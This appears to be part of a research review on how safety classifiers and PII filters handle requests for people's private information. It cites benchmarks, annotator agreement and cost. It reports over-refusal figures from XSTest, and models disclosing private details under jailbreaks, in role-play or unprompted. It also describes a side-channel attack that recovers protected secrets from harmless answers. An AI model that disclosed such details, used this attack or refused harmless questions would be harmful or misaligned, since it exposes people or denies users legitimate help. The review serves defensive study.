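Many of the systems in these three studies are no longer their developers' latest. Meta has replaced Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3 with Llama Guard 4, OpenAI has a newer moderation model than the one that scored 0%, OpenSafetyLab has replaced MD-Judge 1, and NVIDIA has a newer classifier than either Aegis model. The general-purpose models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested are also several generations old. The results still matter to operators who have not upgraded, but they don't show how well current classifiers work.

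More recently, *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) described Iris, a classifier from the AI company Reflection. Iris gives each request or answer 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. An operator can raise the threshold for flagging content to reduce false alarms or lower it to catch more violations.

The researchers compared Iris with seven other open models on 3,195 requests, of which 1,479 were harmful. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of the safe requests, which makes the recall figures easier to compare than those for the GDPR test. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests. The next best model in the main comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, caught 66.1%.

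That lead depends on the settings. Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% when the researchers had it reason less before its verdict. At a 10% limit on false positives, Iris caught 88.6% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 87.3%, so the gap almost disappeared. Ovalle and colleagues explain that reasoning models tend to give verdicts with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Many safe and harmful items then have similar scores, and a threshold strict enough to meet a 5% limit discards many correct flags. DeepSeek's recall on requests was only 46.6% at the 5% limit.

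Privacy, one of the 14 categories, covers content that exposes sensitive identifiers the user didn't supply, invades someone's privacy, or provides personal information that could compromise their physical, digital or financial security. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 97 of 112 privacy requests, or 86.6%. The next best models were the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which each caught 91, or 81.2%. A difference of six requests is too small to be strong evidence that Iris is better at this task.

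Iris has a clearer advantage on answers. It caught 62 of 65 answers that violated privacy (95.4%), while the best other models, Mistral's Shieldstral and Qwen3Guard in strict mode, each caught 42 (64.6%). Iris caught just as many privacy requests and answers when the researchers counted only its privacy score, so it was classifying them as privacy violations and not just flagging them for some other harm.

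These results suggest that privacy requests are not unusually difficult for a classifier with a suitable rule. Iris's recall on them was above its average for all requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught four out of five when given Reflection's policy in its instructions. Part of Reflection's definition closely resembles Meta's rule for Llama Guard 4. It lists the same three kinds of security and also describes content instead of requests, which evidently doesn't prevent a classifier from catching requests. The test didn't include Llama Guard 4, so it can't show whether Meta trained that model to apply its rule to requests as well.

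There are good reasons to expect lower recall elsewhere. Reflection built both Iris and the test, and applied its own policy to both. The test is entirely in English. The privacy category is broad, so few of the 112 requests may ask for a named person's address. A bare request with no sign of bad intent may also be harder to recognise than the others. None of the 19 classifiers in the GDPR test appears in this comparison, so the difference between the two sets of scores does not measure progress.

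The 5% limit also applies to all safe requests combined. Iris could flag far more than 5% of harmless questions about people, such as a request for a dentist's office number, if its false alarms were concentrated among them. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations. For a product that often handles contact details, that sample would need to include many legitimate requests for them.

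## Why can a request for private information pass unflagged?

Iris caught 87% of the privacy requests in its developers' test, so a classifier with a suitable rule can recognise many of them. Some misses come from how developers train classifiers, and better training could remove them. Others occur because the classifier never receives the fact that makes a request harmful.

### Requests in ordinary words

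Someone who wants a plumber's phone number and someone who wants the number of a former partner in hiding can both send just a name and a request for the number. Neither message contains a threat or a slur or mentions a dangerous substance, so a classifier trained to detect those signs will find nothing to flag.

There is some evidence that classifiers depend on particular words. Zaratiana and colleagues read a sample of GLiGuard's errors on five benchmarks and found that it had flagged harmless messages containing words such as "charge" or "punish" and passed some harmful ones without such words. The paper gives examples of both patterns but no rates.

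The category results of Kang and colleagues also fit this explanation. On examples based on Instagram's rules, their classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. Hateful posts usually contain hateful words, but a fake profile can read exactly like a real one. However, Kang and colleagues suggest that developers have neglected some categories, which would produce the same gap. Impersonation is also a different harm from a privacy violation, so these results are indirect evidence at best.

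More training examples could fix much of this problem. A developer can use them to teach a classifier that a question about a named person's home address is itself a warning sign, even if the user is polite. But this would also cause false alarms. If the rule covers phone numbers too, the classifier will flag customers who want a plumber's number along with someone who wants a former partner's, unless the messages contain some other clue.

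### Facts outside the text

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory in 2004 that explains why the words are often not enough. Her theory, contextual integrity, doesn't divide facts into secret and public ones. It asks whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, list the five parameters that describe a flow:

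- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information, such as an address or a diagnosis
- the terms of transmission, such as confidence, consent or a legal order.

They illustrate the theory with an example in which Steve confides in his close friend Nancy about his struggles with his sexual orientation. If Nancy then tells Bob, she violates Steve's privacy, even though the information is no more sensitive than before. The sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing all differ between the two conversations, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

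Suppose a housing charity has a chatbot that can search its client files, and someone types "What is Anna's new address?" Whether the request is acceptable can depend entirely on who is asking.

| Parameter | First case | Second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The charity's chatbot | The charity's chatbot |
| Recipient | Anna's caseworker | The former husband she is hiding from |
| Subject | Anna | Anna |
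| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Terms | Anna gave it to the charity in confidence | Anna gave it to the charity in confidence |
| Verdict | Proper | Serious violation |

The question is identical in both cases, and so is the answer. Suppose a classifier receives only the question and flags it with probability f. Over many such requests, it will flag the same share f of the caseworkers' questions and the former husbands' questions, so its recall on these requests equals its false-positive rate. The best classifier on the GDPR requests had a gap of 71 points between those two rates, but here the gap is zero. A larger model or a million more examples could change f, but the gap would still be zero.

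This argument rests on logic alone, but there is also fairly good evidence that people judge privacy this way. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) cites a 2016 study by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin in which people rated short scenarios. The actor, the type of information and its use explained their ratings better than their gender, age or general concern about privacy did.

Missing facts can also affect the training labels. *Aegis2.0* used the "Needs Caution" label partly for conversations that lacked the context needed to judge them, and it counted those conversations as safe. This teaches a classifier to pass a message when the deciding fact is missing, as it usually is in a bare request for an address.

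Supplying the missing fact would help only if the model used it properly. Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of four openly released chat models as they processed scenarios that stated who would receive the information and on what terms. A simple statistical test on that activity could separate proper flows of information from improper ones. It scored up to 0.84 on a separate benchmark, where 0.5 is chance, so the models' internal activity reflected much of the relevant context.

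Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for sharing information and half for keeping a secret. The model disclosed private information in 42.5% of the scenarios and did what the scenario called for in the rest, so every error was a disclosure. If only the secret-keeping scenarios could produce leaks, it gave away the secret in 85 of those 100.

In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) found a similar weakness when they had one language model hold private information and another seek it. The models holding the information shared it with people who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with people who weren't entitled to it. Both studies tested chat models, so a dedicated classifier might do better with the same facts.

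Even a full description of the flow can fail to settle whether a request is acceptable, because someone still has to decide which norm applies. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises software versions of contextual integrity for fixing the norms in advance, from legal codes, surveys or the researchers' own judgement. Laws don't always match the norms people live by, and a survey of individual preferences can miss what a community expects. This seems a serious problem when the request is for something like a neighbour's salary, which is public in some places and private in others. It matters much less in Anna's case, since hardly any community would approve of giving her address to the man she fled.

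### Harmless facts that add up

Some privacy violations are made up of parts that are each harmless. Suppose five posts each reveal a fact that is true of one person in ten. If the facts are independent, only one person in 100,000 fits all five, which may be enough to identify somebody in a city. A classifier that checks each post separately would correctly pass all five.

The Meta AI profile of Kalie Robins's daughters grew this way, but the case doesn't show how often a classifier would detect it.

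The nearest evidence comes from errors made by GLiGuard, a classifier that processes each message by itself. Zaratiana and colleagues found that many of its apparent misses on Aegis 2.0 were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one.", which annotators had labelled unsafe because of the earlier conversation. They reasonably blame the test for these misses, since nobody could classify such a fragment without the rest of the exchange. But a classifier in a product will lack the same context if the product sends it one message at a time.

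On some subjects, classifiers do better when they receive the whole conversation. Kang and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on single requests and on conversations about computer code and cyberattacks. Twelve did better on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cyberattacks, with an average gain of more than five points of F1. In the GDPR part of the test, where safe conversations are unusually hard to classify, most of the stronger classifiers were worse at separating safe from unsafe conversations than at separating safe from unsafe requests.

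Longer context also creates difficulties. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle information about several people at once, summarises two earlier benchmarks. In one, models could identify the context of a conversation but struggled when the conversation mixed topics or moved between settings. In the other, models with a stored profile of a user often disclosed sensitive details the task did not require.

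Developers could probably reduce these misses by training classifiers on long conversations in which a user gradually builds a profile of someone. Some misses would remain, because a user may already know four of the five facts in a profile and ask only for the fifth. The conversation then contains one harmless question, and the classifier has no record of the other four facts.

### Innocent requests that produce private answers

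Sometimes a harmless request gets an answer that exposes someone. Models trained on Enron's emails gave out real addresses in response to near-empty prompts, and people looking for a pharmacy or a clinic reached Fernando. Both cases are solid evidence that this happens, but neither shows how often current commercial chatbots do it.

A classifier can't predict from the request whether the answer will contain private data, because that depends on what the main model has memorised or what its search returns, and the classifier has access to neither. A developer could train a classifier to flag prompts that had made a particular model leak private data, but it would learn the quirks of that one model's memory, block innocent users, and need retraining whenever the developer updated the main model.

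### Rare examples and disputed labels

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and few of the examples in BeaverTails or Aegis 2.0 concern privacy. A classifier can therefore do well on average in training while doing badly on privacy, just as it can on a benchmark.

A shortage of training examples may matter less than one would expect, though. The *Aegis2.0* researchers trained their classifier on few privacy examples, yet it often assigned the privacy category when they ran it on WildGuard's data. They think many of these messages were about hacking, phishing and ransomware, but they had no category labels to check the results against. The classifier may have learned to recognise the theft of personal data, which has a distinctive vocabulary, but not a polite question about where someone lives.

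The labels are another source of error. In BeaverTails, pairs of annotators agreed on whether an example was safe about 82% of the time, according to Ji and colleagues, and *Aegis2.0* reports overall agreement of about 74%. Both figures cover all kinds of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models relabel 32,460 examples from nine datasets, and the models did not fully agree on 12,327 (38%). This figure overstates the disagreement about safety, because full agreement also required the models to choose the same categories, and more than a third of the unsafe examples belonged to several.

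Other researchers have measured agreement on privacy alone, though they asked people to judge different things.

- *Is Your Model Sensitive?* (2022) had four annotators detect and classify sensitive personal data in sentences.
- *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) collected ratings of how private a text is, from an average of 55 people per text.
- *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* collected judgements on four sets of privacy questions, the last of them about keeping confidences among several people.
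- *SkillPrivus* (2026) had three annotators decide whether skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, used personal data appropriately.

Most of these studies report Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same chance level and maximum as Cohen's kappa but works for any number of labellers. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

| What people judged | Source | Agreement between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
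| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive data in a sentence | *Is Your Model Sensitive?* | – | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| How private a text is | *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* | – | 0.39 |
| Three sets of privacy questions | *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* | 71% to 77% | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Keeping a confidence | *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* | 91% | 0.07 |
| Appropriate use of data by a skill | *SkillPrivus* | 83% | 0.38 |

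People agree well on whether a sentence contains sensitive data, but much less on how private the information is or who should have it. Small differences between rows mean little because the tasks and rating scales differ, but the gap between the first row and the others is wide. Contextual integrity would predict this gap, since the first task depends only on the text and the others depend on norms.

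The alpha of 0.07 is misleading, because nearly everyone gave the same verdict on nearly every case. *SkillPrivus* explains that chance-corrected measures fall when one label dominates, even if people mostly agree. Here pairs disagreed 9.2% of the time, so an alpha of 0.07 implies that chance alone would produce about 0.092 / 0.93, or 9.9%, disagreement. With two possible labels, that happens when about 95% of the answers are the same. The three sets above this one are better evidence of real disagreement, because pairs differed on roughly a quarter of the answers.

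The clearest breakdown of labeller agreement by kind of information comes from a study of images. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), two or three people labelled each of 65 images for 22 private attributes. They agreed more than 90% of the time on medical and financial information, but only 55% to 68% of the time on ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. If the same pattern holds for text, the labels available to a classifier will be fairly reliable for bank statements and diagnoses but poor for the kinds of facts that models infer from someone's posts.

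People disagree about what is private, which limits how much extra training can improve a classifier. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model, with 150 million parameters, trained to rate how private a text is. Its agreement with individual people averaged an alpha of 0.51, compared with 0.54 between two people. More examples of the same kind could hardly raise the model's score, because people agree with each other only slightly more than the model already agrees with them.

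Clearer instructions can raise the limit. Ji and colleagues first had annotators judge in one step whether an exchange was harmful, and disputes made much of the data unusable. They then had annotators check each exchange against 14 separate categories, and agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. A privacy rule that distinguished office numbers from personal ones might similarly settle many disputes. It would not settle all of them because, as *Say Something Else* (2026) notes, people's views of what violates privacy vary with their experiences and preferences.

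### What better training can fix

A developer who collected enough good examples could close part of the gap. In the workplace part of Kang and colleagues' test, the safe examples are lightly edited versions of unsafe ones. On rules drawn from companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, IBM's Granite Guardian 5B caught 80% of the violations with an F1 of 85%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 10%. Privacy is only one of several workplace harms in that set, but the result shows that a classifier can tell nearly identical texts apart when the difference is in the wording.

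To test the effect of training directly, Mo and colleagues trained existing classifiers further on part of their relabelled collection, which includes privacy examples from BeaverTails, WildGuard and Aegis 2.0. Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 for separating safe from unsafe examples rose from 70% to 90%. Its average F1 for naming the right category rose from 4% to 69%, though some of that gain must come from learning the collection's category names.

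The improvement carried over poorly to new material. The retrained classifier's category F1 was 29% on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, two datasets not used in training. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had reached 91% on safe versus unsafe after the same training, scored 37%. Neither dataset was built to cover privacy, so the drop may not apply to requests for addresses, but it suggests that an operator should train on requests like those its own users send.

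These experiments don't address the structural misses, because the benchmarks mostly exclude them. In Kang and colleagues' test, the wording is meant to be enough to classify a request, but a real user who asks for an address often states no purpose. More examples and clearer rules can train a classifier to treat home addresses as sensitive, detect that a long conversation is turning into a profile, or count a diagnosis as personal information, but they can't show who is typing, whether Anna is in hiding, what the user already knows, or what the main model has memorised.

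How much this matters depends on how many harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones. Call that share s. If a classifier catches a share R of the other harmful requests and flags a share f of the indistinguishable ones, its overall recall is

(1 − s) × R + s × f

Suppose R is 95% and the operator will accept false alarms on only 5% of ordinary-looking requests, so f is 5%. If s is 10%, overall recall is 86%. If s is 40%, recall falls to 59%, however well the developer has trained the classifier. Raising f would catch more of the dangerous requests that look ordinary, but each point gained on those would add a point to the false-positive rate on the plumber's customers. None of the benchmarks measures s, and those that rely on clearly written violations probably make it look smaller than it is.

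## Can a filter catch the private information in the answer instead?

A filter that checks the answer can look for an address in the text instead of guessing whether the question will bring one out. But it can't tell Anna's caseworker from the man she is hiding from, since both would get the same answer. It also has to decide whether an address it finds is private, and most tools are much worse at that than at finding addresses.

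### How software finds personal data

The simplest PII detectors use patterns. A rule might look for an @ sign between two runs of characters, or for 12 to 19 digits in a row, and flag whatever matches. Some rules add a checksum, a calculation that every genuine number passes, such as the Luhn formula for payment cards. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. For example, 1230 passes because 0 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, but 1231 fails because its total is 11.

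A random string of digits passes the checksum one time in ten, so checking it removes about 90% of the false alarms from order numbers and the like. Phone numbers, street addresses and US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so a rule can only match their format.

A trained tagger also uses the surrounding words. OpenAI (2026) describes one called Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It recognises eight kinds of detail, including private people's names, addresses and phone numbers, as well as account numbers and passwords. Each kind has four labels, for a token that begins the detail, continues it, ends it, or is the whole detail. One more label marks ordinary text, which makes 33. Privacy Filter first calculates the probability of each label for every token. It then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so the middle of an address can't appear without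 a beginning. Operators can adjust this second step to mask more or less text.

The third method uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. The operator gives it the request, the answer and a written definition of a violation, and it returns a verdict. The judge can take meaning into account, but it costs more to run and its mistakes are harder to predict.

### Why a format is not a violation

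A filter that looks for phone numbers matches a bakery's number as well as the private number of the woman who lives upstairs. If a chatbot tells a stranger that "she lives above the bakery", anyone who knows the town can find her, but the filter misses the sentence because it contains no number or street name.

Taggers can do better on the bakery's number. OpenAI defines each contact label by its connection to a private person, so in principle Privacy Filter should mask the woman's number but not the bakery's. OpenAI's *Built by Privacy, for Privacy* (2025) gives a similar example, distinguishing an official business address from a private individual's contact details.

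In practice, private information is hard to separate from public information. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and can mask public organisations and places when the context is ambiguous. In the sample email OpenAI used to introduce the tool, the filter masks a product's launch date as a private date, although that label is meant for dates that identify a private person. The mistake is harmless, but it occurred in a short email with a plain meaning.

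The eight labels also leave out much personal information. "Above the bakery" might count as a specific location, but a sentence about the woman's depression fits none of the labels. An operator who wants to cover health has to train the model further, because it can't be given new rules while it is running.

OpenAI reports 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts. These scores measure whether the tagger finds the details that the dataset marks as personal. They don't measure whether anyone should have received those details, because the texts have no recipient. This kind of test suits a tool for cleaning training data and logs, where removing every private address is usually right. But in a chatbot's answer, the same address may belong to the user who asked for it.

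### Detectors on a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain a detail that the final answer leaves out. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models synthetic personal details and then asked for them back, under a policy against repeating them. They ran 1,100 samples per model, 100 for each of 11 kinds of detail. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average share of outputs that repeated the detail from 52.3% to 86.3%.

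The researchers then ran five gatekeepers on the step-by-step outputs:

- a set of pattern rules
- a statistical classifier that weighs words and pairs of words by how often they occur
- GLiNER2, a trained tagger with 205 million parameters
- OpenAI's o4-mini as a judge
- Anthropic's Claude Opus as a judge.

In the detailed results, a miss is an output that repeated the exact detail, ignoring capitals and spacing, and that the gatekeeper let through. Elsewhere the paper defines recall as the share of sensitive tokens that a model leaked, which is a different quantity. Its summary gives GLiNER2 an average recall of 56%, but the miss counts imply 97%. The table below adds up those counts across the six models.

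| Detail | Outputs that leaked it | Missed by rules | Missed by statistical classifier | Missed by GLiNER2 | Missed by o4-mini | Missed by Claude Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 584 | 584 | 579 | 0 | 433 | 5 |
| Sex | 599 | 599 | 7 | 0 | 275 | 0 |
| Job title | 597 | 597 | 427 | 0 | 559 | 11 |
| Company | 579 | 579 | 466 | 4 | 417 | 4 |
| Date of birth | 528 | 333 | 347 | 0 | 254 | 44 |
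| Phone number | 493 | 236 | 457 | 4 | 158 | 102 |
| Email address | 544 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 149 | 52 |
| IP address | 553 | 262 | 490 | 54 | 301 | 111 |
| MAC address (a device's hardware number) | 559 | 0 | 336 | 99 | 231 | 107 |
| Social Security number | 410 | 278 | 329 | 0 | 78 | 115 |
| Credit card number | 251 | 0 | 244 | 0 | 38 | 5 |
| All | 5,697 | 3,468 | 3,768 | 161 | 2,893 | 556 |

For o4-mini, the paper counts 47 fewer leaks of a person's sex, so its total is out of 5,650.

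The rules caught every email address, card number and MAC address. They missed every name, job title, company and sex. The researchers had written no rules for these details and could hardly have done so, because they have no fixed format. The rules also missed 68% of the Social Security numbers and 48% of the phone numbers, probably because they matched only Social Security numbers with a hyphen and phone numbers with a plus sign. More careful patterns would catch many of the missed numbers.

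GLiNER2 missed under 3% of the leaks but raised many false alarms. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, repeated the phone number in 50 of its 100 outputs, and GLiNER2's F1 of 0.667 means it flagged all 100. Overall, GLiNER2's scores imply it flagged nearly all of the 253 DeepSeek-R1 outputs that did not repeat the private detail. Some of those may have contained an altered number, which the researchers did not count as a leak. Even so, an operator who blocked every answer GLiNER2 flagged would block many harmless ones from this model.

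Claude Opus missed about 10% of the leaks overall, but 331 of its 556 misses were in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It missed all 50 Social Security numbers in those outputs, though it caught all 197 in outputs from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral. An operator would therefore need to test a judge on outputs from the model it will check.

The o4-mini judge missed about half of the leaks, and Ahrend and colleagues conclude that the judge's capability matters. They are probably right, but they also gave Claude Opus fuller instructions, including a list of high-risk details it must always flag, which may explain part of the gap between the two judges.

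The test favoured the judges and GLiNER2, because the researchers told them which kind of detail to look for. It also measured whether they detected a detail, not whether revealing it breached anyone's privacy. The prompts presented each detail as the user's own, and a chatbot does not normally expose anyone by repeating a user's phone number to that user. The danger arises if someone else can read the reasoning, for example in stored logs.

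### Guard models against human labels

A harder test is whether a tool can recognize when an answer reveals something about a particular person. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25,000 requests for 70 kinds of personal detail about 50 people, using 55 jailbreak strategies. They took most of the names from the Enron emails. They sent the requests to five openly released models, two of them altered to refuse less, and collected 125,000 pairs of prompt and answer.

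Guard models and language-model judges disagreed widely about these answers. The researchers had no human labels for the full set, so they could measure disagreement but not accuracy. They then sampled 350 pairs, and people labelled 218 as disclosures and 132 as not.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.69% | −0.022 |
| Always answering "disclosure" | 62.29% | 0 |
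| Best single guard model (OpenThinker) | 69.21% | 0.343 |
| Majority vote of five language-model judges | 70.36% | 0.336 |
| Best single judge (Qwen3-8B) | 80.34% | 0.599 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, running on Qwen3.5-27B | 81.07% | 0.626 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, running on Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.43% | 0.708 |

The second row is the score of a program that answers "disclosure" every time, which would be right on 218 of the 350 examples. That program would score almost 12 points higher than the guards' majority vote, whose kappa was at chance level. The best guard scored seven points higher than the program, but its score is slightly inflated because the researchers chose it from 12 guards using the same examples.

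This is a poor result for detecting disclosure, but most guard models are built to classify exchanges as safe or unsafe. An answer that ignores the question about a named person and explains how to break into computers is unsafe but discloses nothing about that person. The 50.69% also measures agreement, not recall, so it doesn't show whether the guards mostly missed disclosures or mostly flagged answers that contained none. Iris's high recall on answers that violate privacy shows that a classifier can do far better when it applies the policy used to label the answers.

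PrivacyEvalClaw is an agent, a language model that can call 33 tools, including guard models, PII detectors and decoders. It makes an initial classification of an answer, calls a tool to test it, and sends follow-up queries when the tools' results conflict. In one case, a model had supplied a vehicle identification number for a named man. The pattern detector missed the number because it had no rule for that type, and a guard model labelled the answer safe. The agent then sent a narrower query to a reasoning tool, which detected that the answer linked an identifier to a person. The agent labelled the answer a disclosure, which matched the human labels.

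It is less clear that the tools produced the improvement. On Qwen3.5-27B, the agent's rate of agreement with people was less than one percentage point higher than that of the best single judge, which runs on a much smaller model. The larger gain came with a stronger underlying model. Nakka and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini compare the full agent with versions missing some of its parts. The full agent scored better on its investigation and overall, but on the verdict it won 24% of comparisons and lost 34% against a version without guard models. Against a version without the tool for resolving disagreements, it won 25% and lost 43%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 answers each, so they are weak evidence that the parts do harm, but they don't support the idea that guard models improved the final verdict.

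The agent was also told to count any realistic-looking personal detail as a disclosure, whether true or invented, while the simpler judges were not told whether invented details counted. Some of the agent's lead may come from this difference in instructions.

The agent is also expensive. It used about 114,000 tokens and cost 2.6 cents per answer, compared with 2,300 tokens and 0.18 cents for a single judge on the same model. A million answers would cost about $26,000, compared with $1,800 for the judge. An auditor could easily afford to run the agent on a few hundred answers, but few operators could run it on every reply.

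### Why the evaluators disagree

Nakka and colleagues trace the disagreement to two causes. The first is a lack of analytical ability. One answer was encoded text that an ordinary decoder turned into a harmless phrase. One guard model's explanation gave the decoded text as a nine-digit number, and another's described the answer as containing the person's taxpayer number. One of the judges reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, treating the number as present but not disclosed because it was encoded. Using a decoder fixes mistakes like these.

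The second cause is that evaluators differ on what counts as leakage. In one case, a user asked for a named person's loan details, and the model repeated the request as a statement with the word "redacted" in place of the details. Three guard models passed this answer and three flagged it. Two passed it because it disclosed nothing private, and the third because it was neutral and followed the user's rules. One of the others flagged it because the answering model had gone along with the request instead of refusing.

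Guards split in the same way over an answer that told the user to contact the authorities for someone's document number. Two passed it, and two flagged it as help in obtaining private information. Gemini's reply to Sherman, which named search services but gave no address, also raises the question of whether pointing to a source counts as help. More capable guards would not settle this, because all of these guards may have interpreted the first answer correctly.

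PrivacyEvalClaw deals with this by using separate labels for disclosure and assistance. A reply like Gemini's would be assistance without disclosure. This is sensible because an operator may want to block both kinds of answer but needs a different remedy for each. Deleting an address leaves the rest of a reply usable, but directions to a people-search site may contain no private information to delete.

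These results come from deliberate attacks, which often produced strange answers, such as stories within stories. Replies to ordinary questions may be easier to judge. The 62% share of disclosures in the sample is also weak evidence of how often models expose people in normal use, because the researchers chose methods and models that would produce disclosures.

The details may also be false. The researchers took the people from the Enron emails, but as far as they know, the emails did not contain the values they asked for. They had no true passport numbers or bank records to check the answers against. The human labels therefore record whether an answer presents something as private information about the person, called apparent disclosure, and not whether the information is true.

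### An invented address for a real person

Models often make up strings that look like personal data, so a filter will have to handle many false addresses attached to real names. Whether these false addresses count as privacy violations affects what the filter should block and how researchers should interpret its scores.

A false address arguably discloses nothing. If a stalker asks where a woman lives and gets a house number that doesn't exist, she is no easier to find. One answer in the PrivacyEvalClaw sample gave a real person's bank account number as 1234567890. This was a disclosure according to both the human label and the agent, though it's hard to see what harm that number could do.

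But an invented address can also belong to somebody. The stalker may then turn up at a stranger's door, much as Fernando got calls from people looking for a pharmacy. An invented detail can also harm the person named, especially if it is about health or conduct. Another answer in the study stated that a named person had had drug overdoses in four decades. If that is false, the answer revealed no secret, but readers who believe it will treat the person as though it had. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which would make little sense if it did not cover false statements about people.

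There is also a practical reason for a filter to ignore whether a detail is true. If an operator could somehow check every address and block only the correct ones, a user could suggest one address after another, and the first refusal would reveal the correct one. Blocking true and false addresses alike avoids this.

The rule in PrivacyEvalClaw seems right for blocking answers, at least for home addresses, private phone numbers and health information. It is wrong for measuring what a model has memorised, because a developer might remove real data from the training text without reducing the number of realistic-looking strings the model produces. Wherever someone can check the details, an audit should report separately how many strings look realistic and how many are real.

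### Secrets that never appear in the text

All of these tools work only if private information leaves some trace in the meaning or form of an answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that it does not always do so. They gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret, then made harmless, unrelated requests. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but a second program, trained on many outputs from the same model, could often recover it from the harmless answers.

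When the secrets were two-digit numbers, the program recovered every one held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit numbers, it recovered 82% of Claude's and 44% of Gemini's, while a blind guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable at four digits.

The leak probably happens because a model told to protect a number also avoids writing it elsewhere, which slightly changes its other output. The models that avoided the number most tended to leak most, with a rank correlation of 0.95. That correlation comes mainly from the gap between models that leaked and models that didn't, so it doesn't explain why some of the leaky models leaked more than others. On Claude Opus 4.6, a longer and more emphatic instruction to keep the secret raised the share of digits the program got right from 5%, which is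 no better than guessing, to 64%.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 a varying selection of 15 facts about a user, such as health conditions and financial events, and had it do routine writing tasks. A trained program then tried to tell from the writing whether a given fact had been in the model's context. It detected 14.0% of the facts that were there, while a language-model judge that looked for them in the text detected 8.2%, with both set to raise false alarms 2.4% of the time. The difference is real but modest, and it rests on a single user's profile. Anyone who relied on one such guess would often be wrong.

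A better taxonomy can't fix this problem for content filters. The request is harmless, so a filter has no reason to flag it. The answer contains no private string to mask and no sentence that implies the secret. The information is in the pattern across many ordinary answers, so a filter could stop the leak only by blocking those answers. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a real defence would have to make the model's output nearly independent of the secret, which has to be done through training rather than filtering. An operator can also leave the secret out of the model's context when a task doesn't need it.

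To carry out the attack, someone must identify the model, query it many times in advance to train the second program, and know the secret's length. The experiments with numbers used random digits that the instructions had singled out for protection, and did not test free text such as a street address. They also involved information in the model's context, so they don't show that the attack could recover a stranger's address from training data. A clinic that puts patients' files in its chatbot's context has some reason to worry about this. But most targeted requests lead to something much cruder. Grok, for example, wrote out people's home addresses in full, so they were in the text for even a simple detector to find.

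## What would it take to catch more, and at what cost?

An operator can catch more targeted requests by lowering a classifier's threshold, but this will also block some people who have a good reason to ask. A process server has to find a defendant before handing over court papers. A reporter needs a phone number to ask someone for comment before publishing an accusation, and bank staff look into a company's directors before lending to it. Other people want to trace a lost relative or find out what a chatbot tells strangers about them. Futurism's test of Grok was also legitimate, but a filter that caught every request for an address would have flagged every query in it.

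A single wrong refusal is usually a minor inconvenience for these users. The process server can use court records or a commercial database instead, losing about an hour. But the total inconvenience also depends on how many harmless requests a filter stops.

### Refusals of harmless privacy questions

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of over-refusal, contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Of the safe questions, 25 ask about public figures and institutions, such as the address of the White House, and 25 ask for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

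In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions, and 15 of those 16 were about privacy. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 new questions of each privacy type and tested four other models on them.

| Model | Source | Public figures and institutions: refused fully / partly | Fictional characters: refused fully / partly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Röttger and colleagues | 8% / 4% | 52% / 4% |
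| Llama 2, original system prompt | Röttger and colleagues | 12% / 0% | 44% / 36% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | Röttger and colleagues | 4% / 0% | 16% / 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yuan and colleagues | 0% / 0% | 8% / 16% |
| Llama 3.3 | Yuan and colleagues | 0% / 0% | 4% / 12% |
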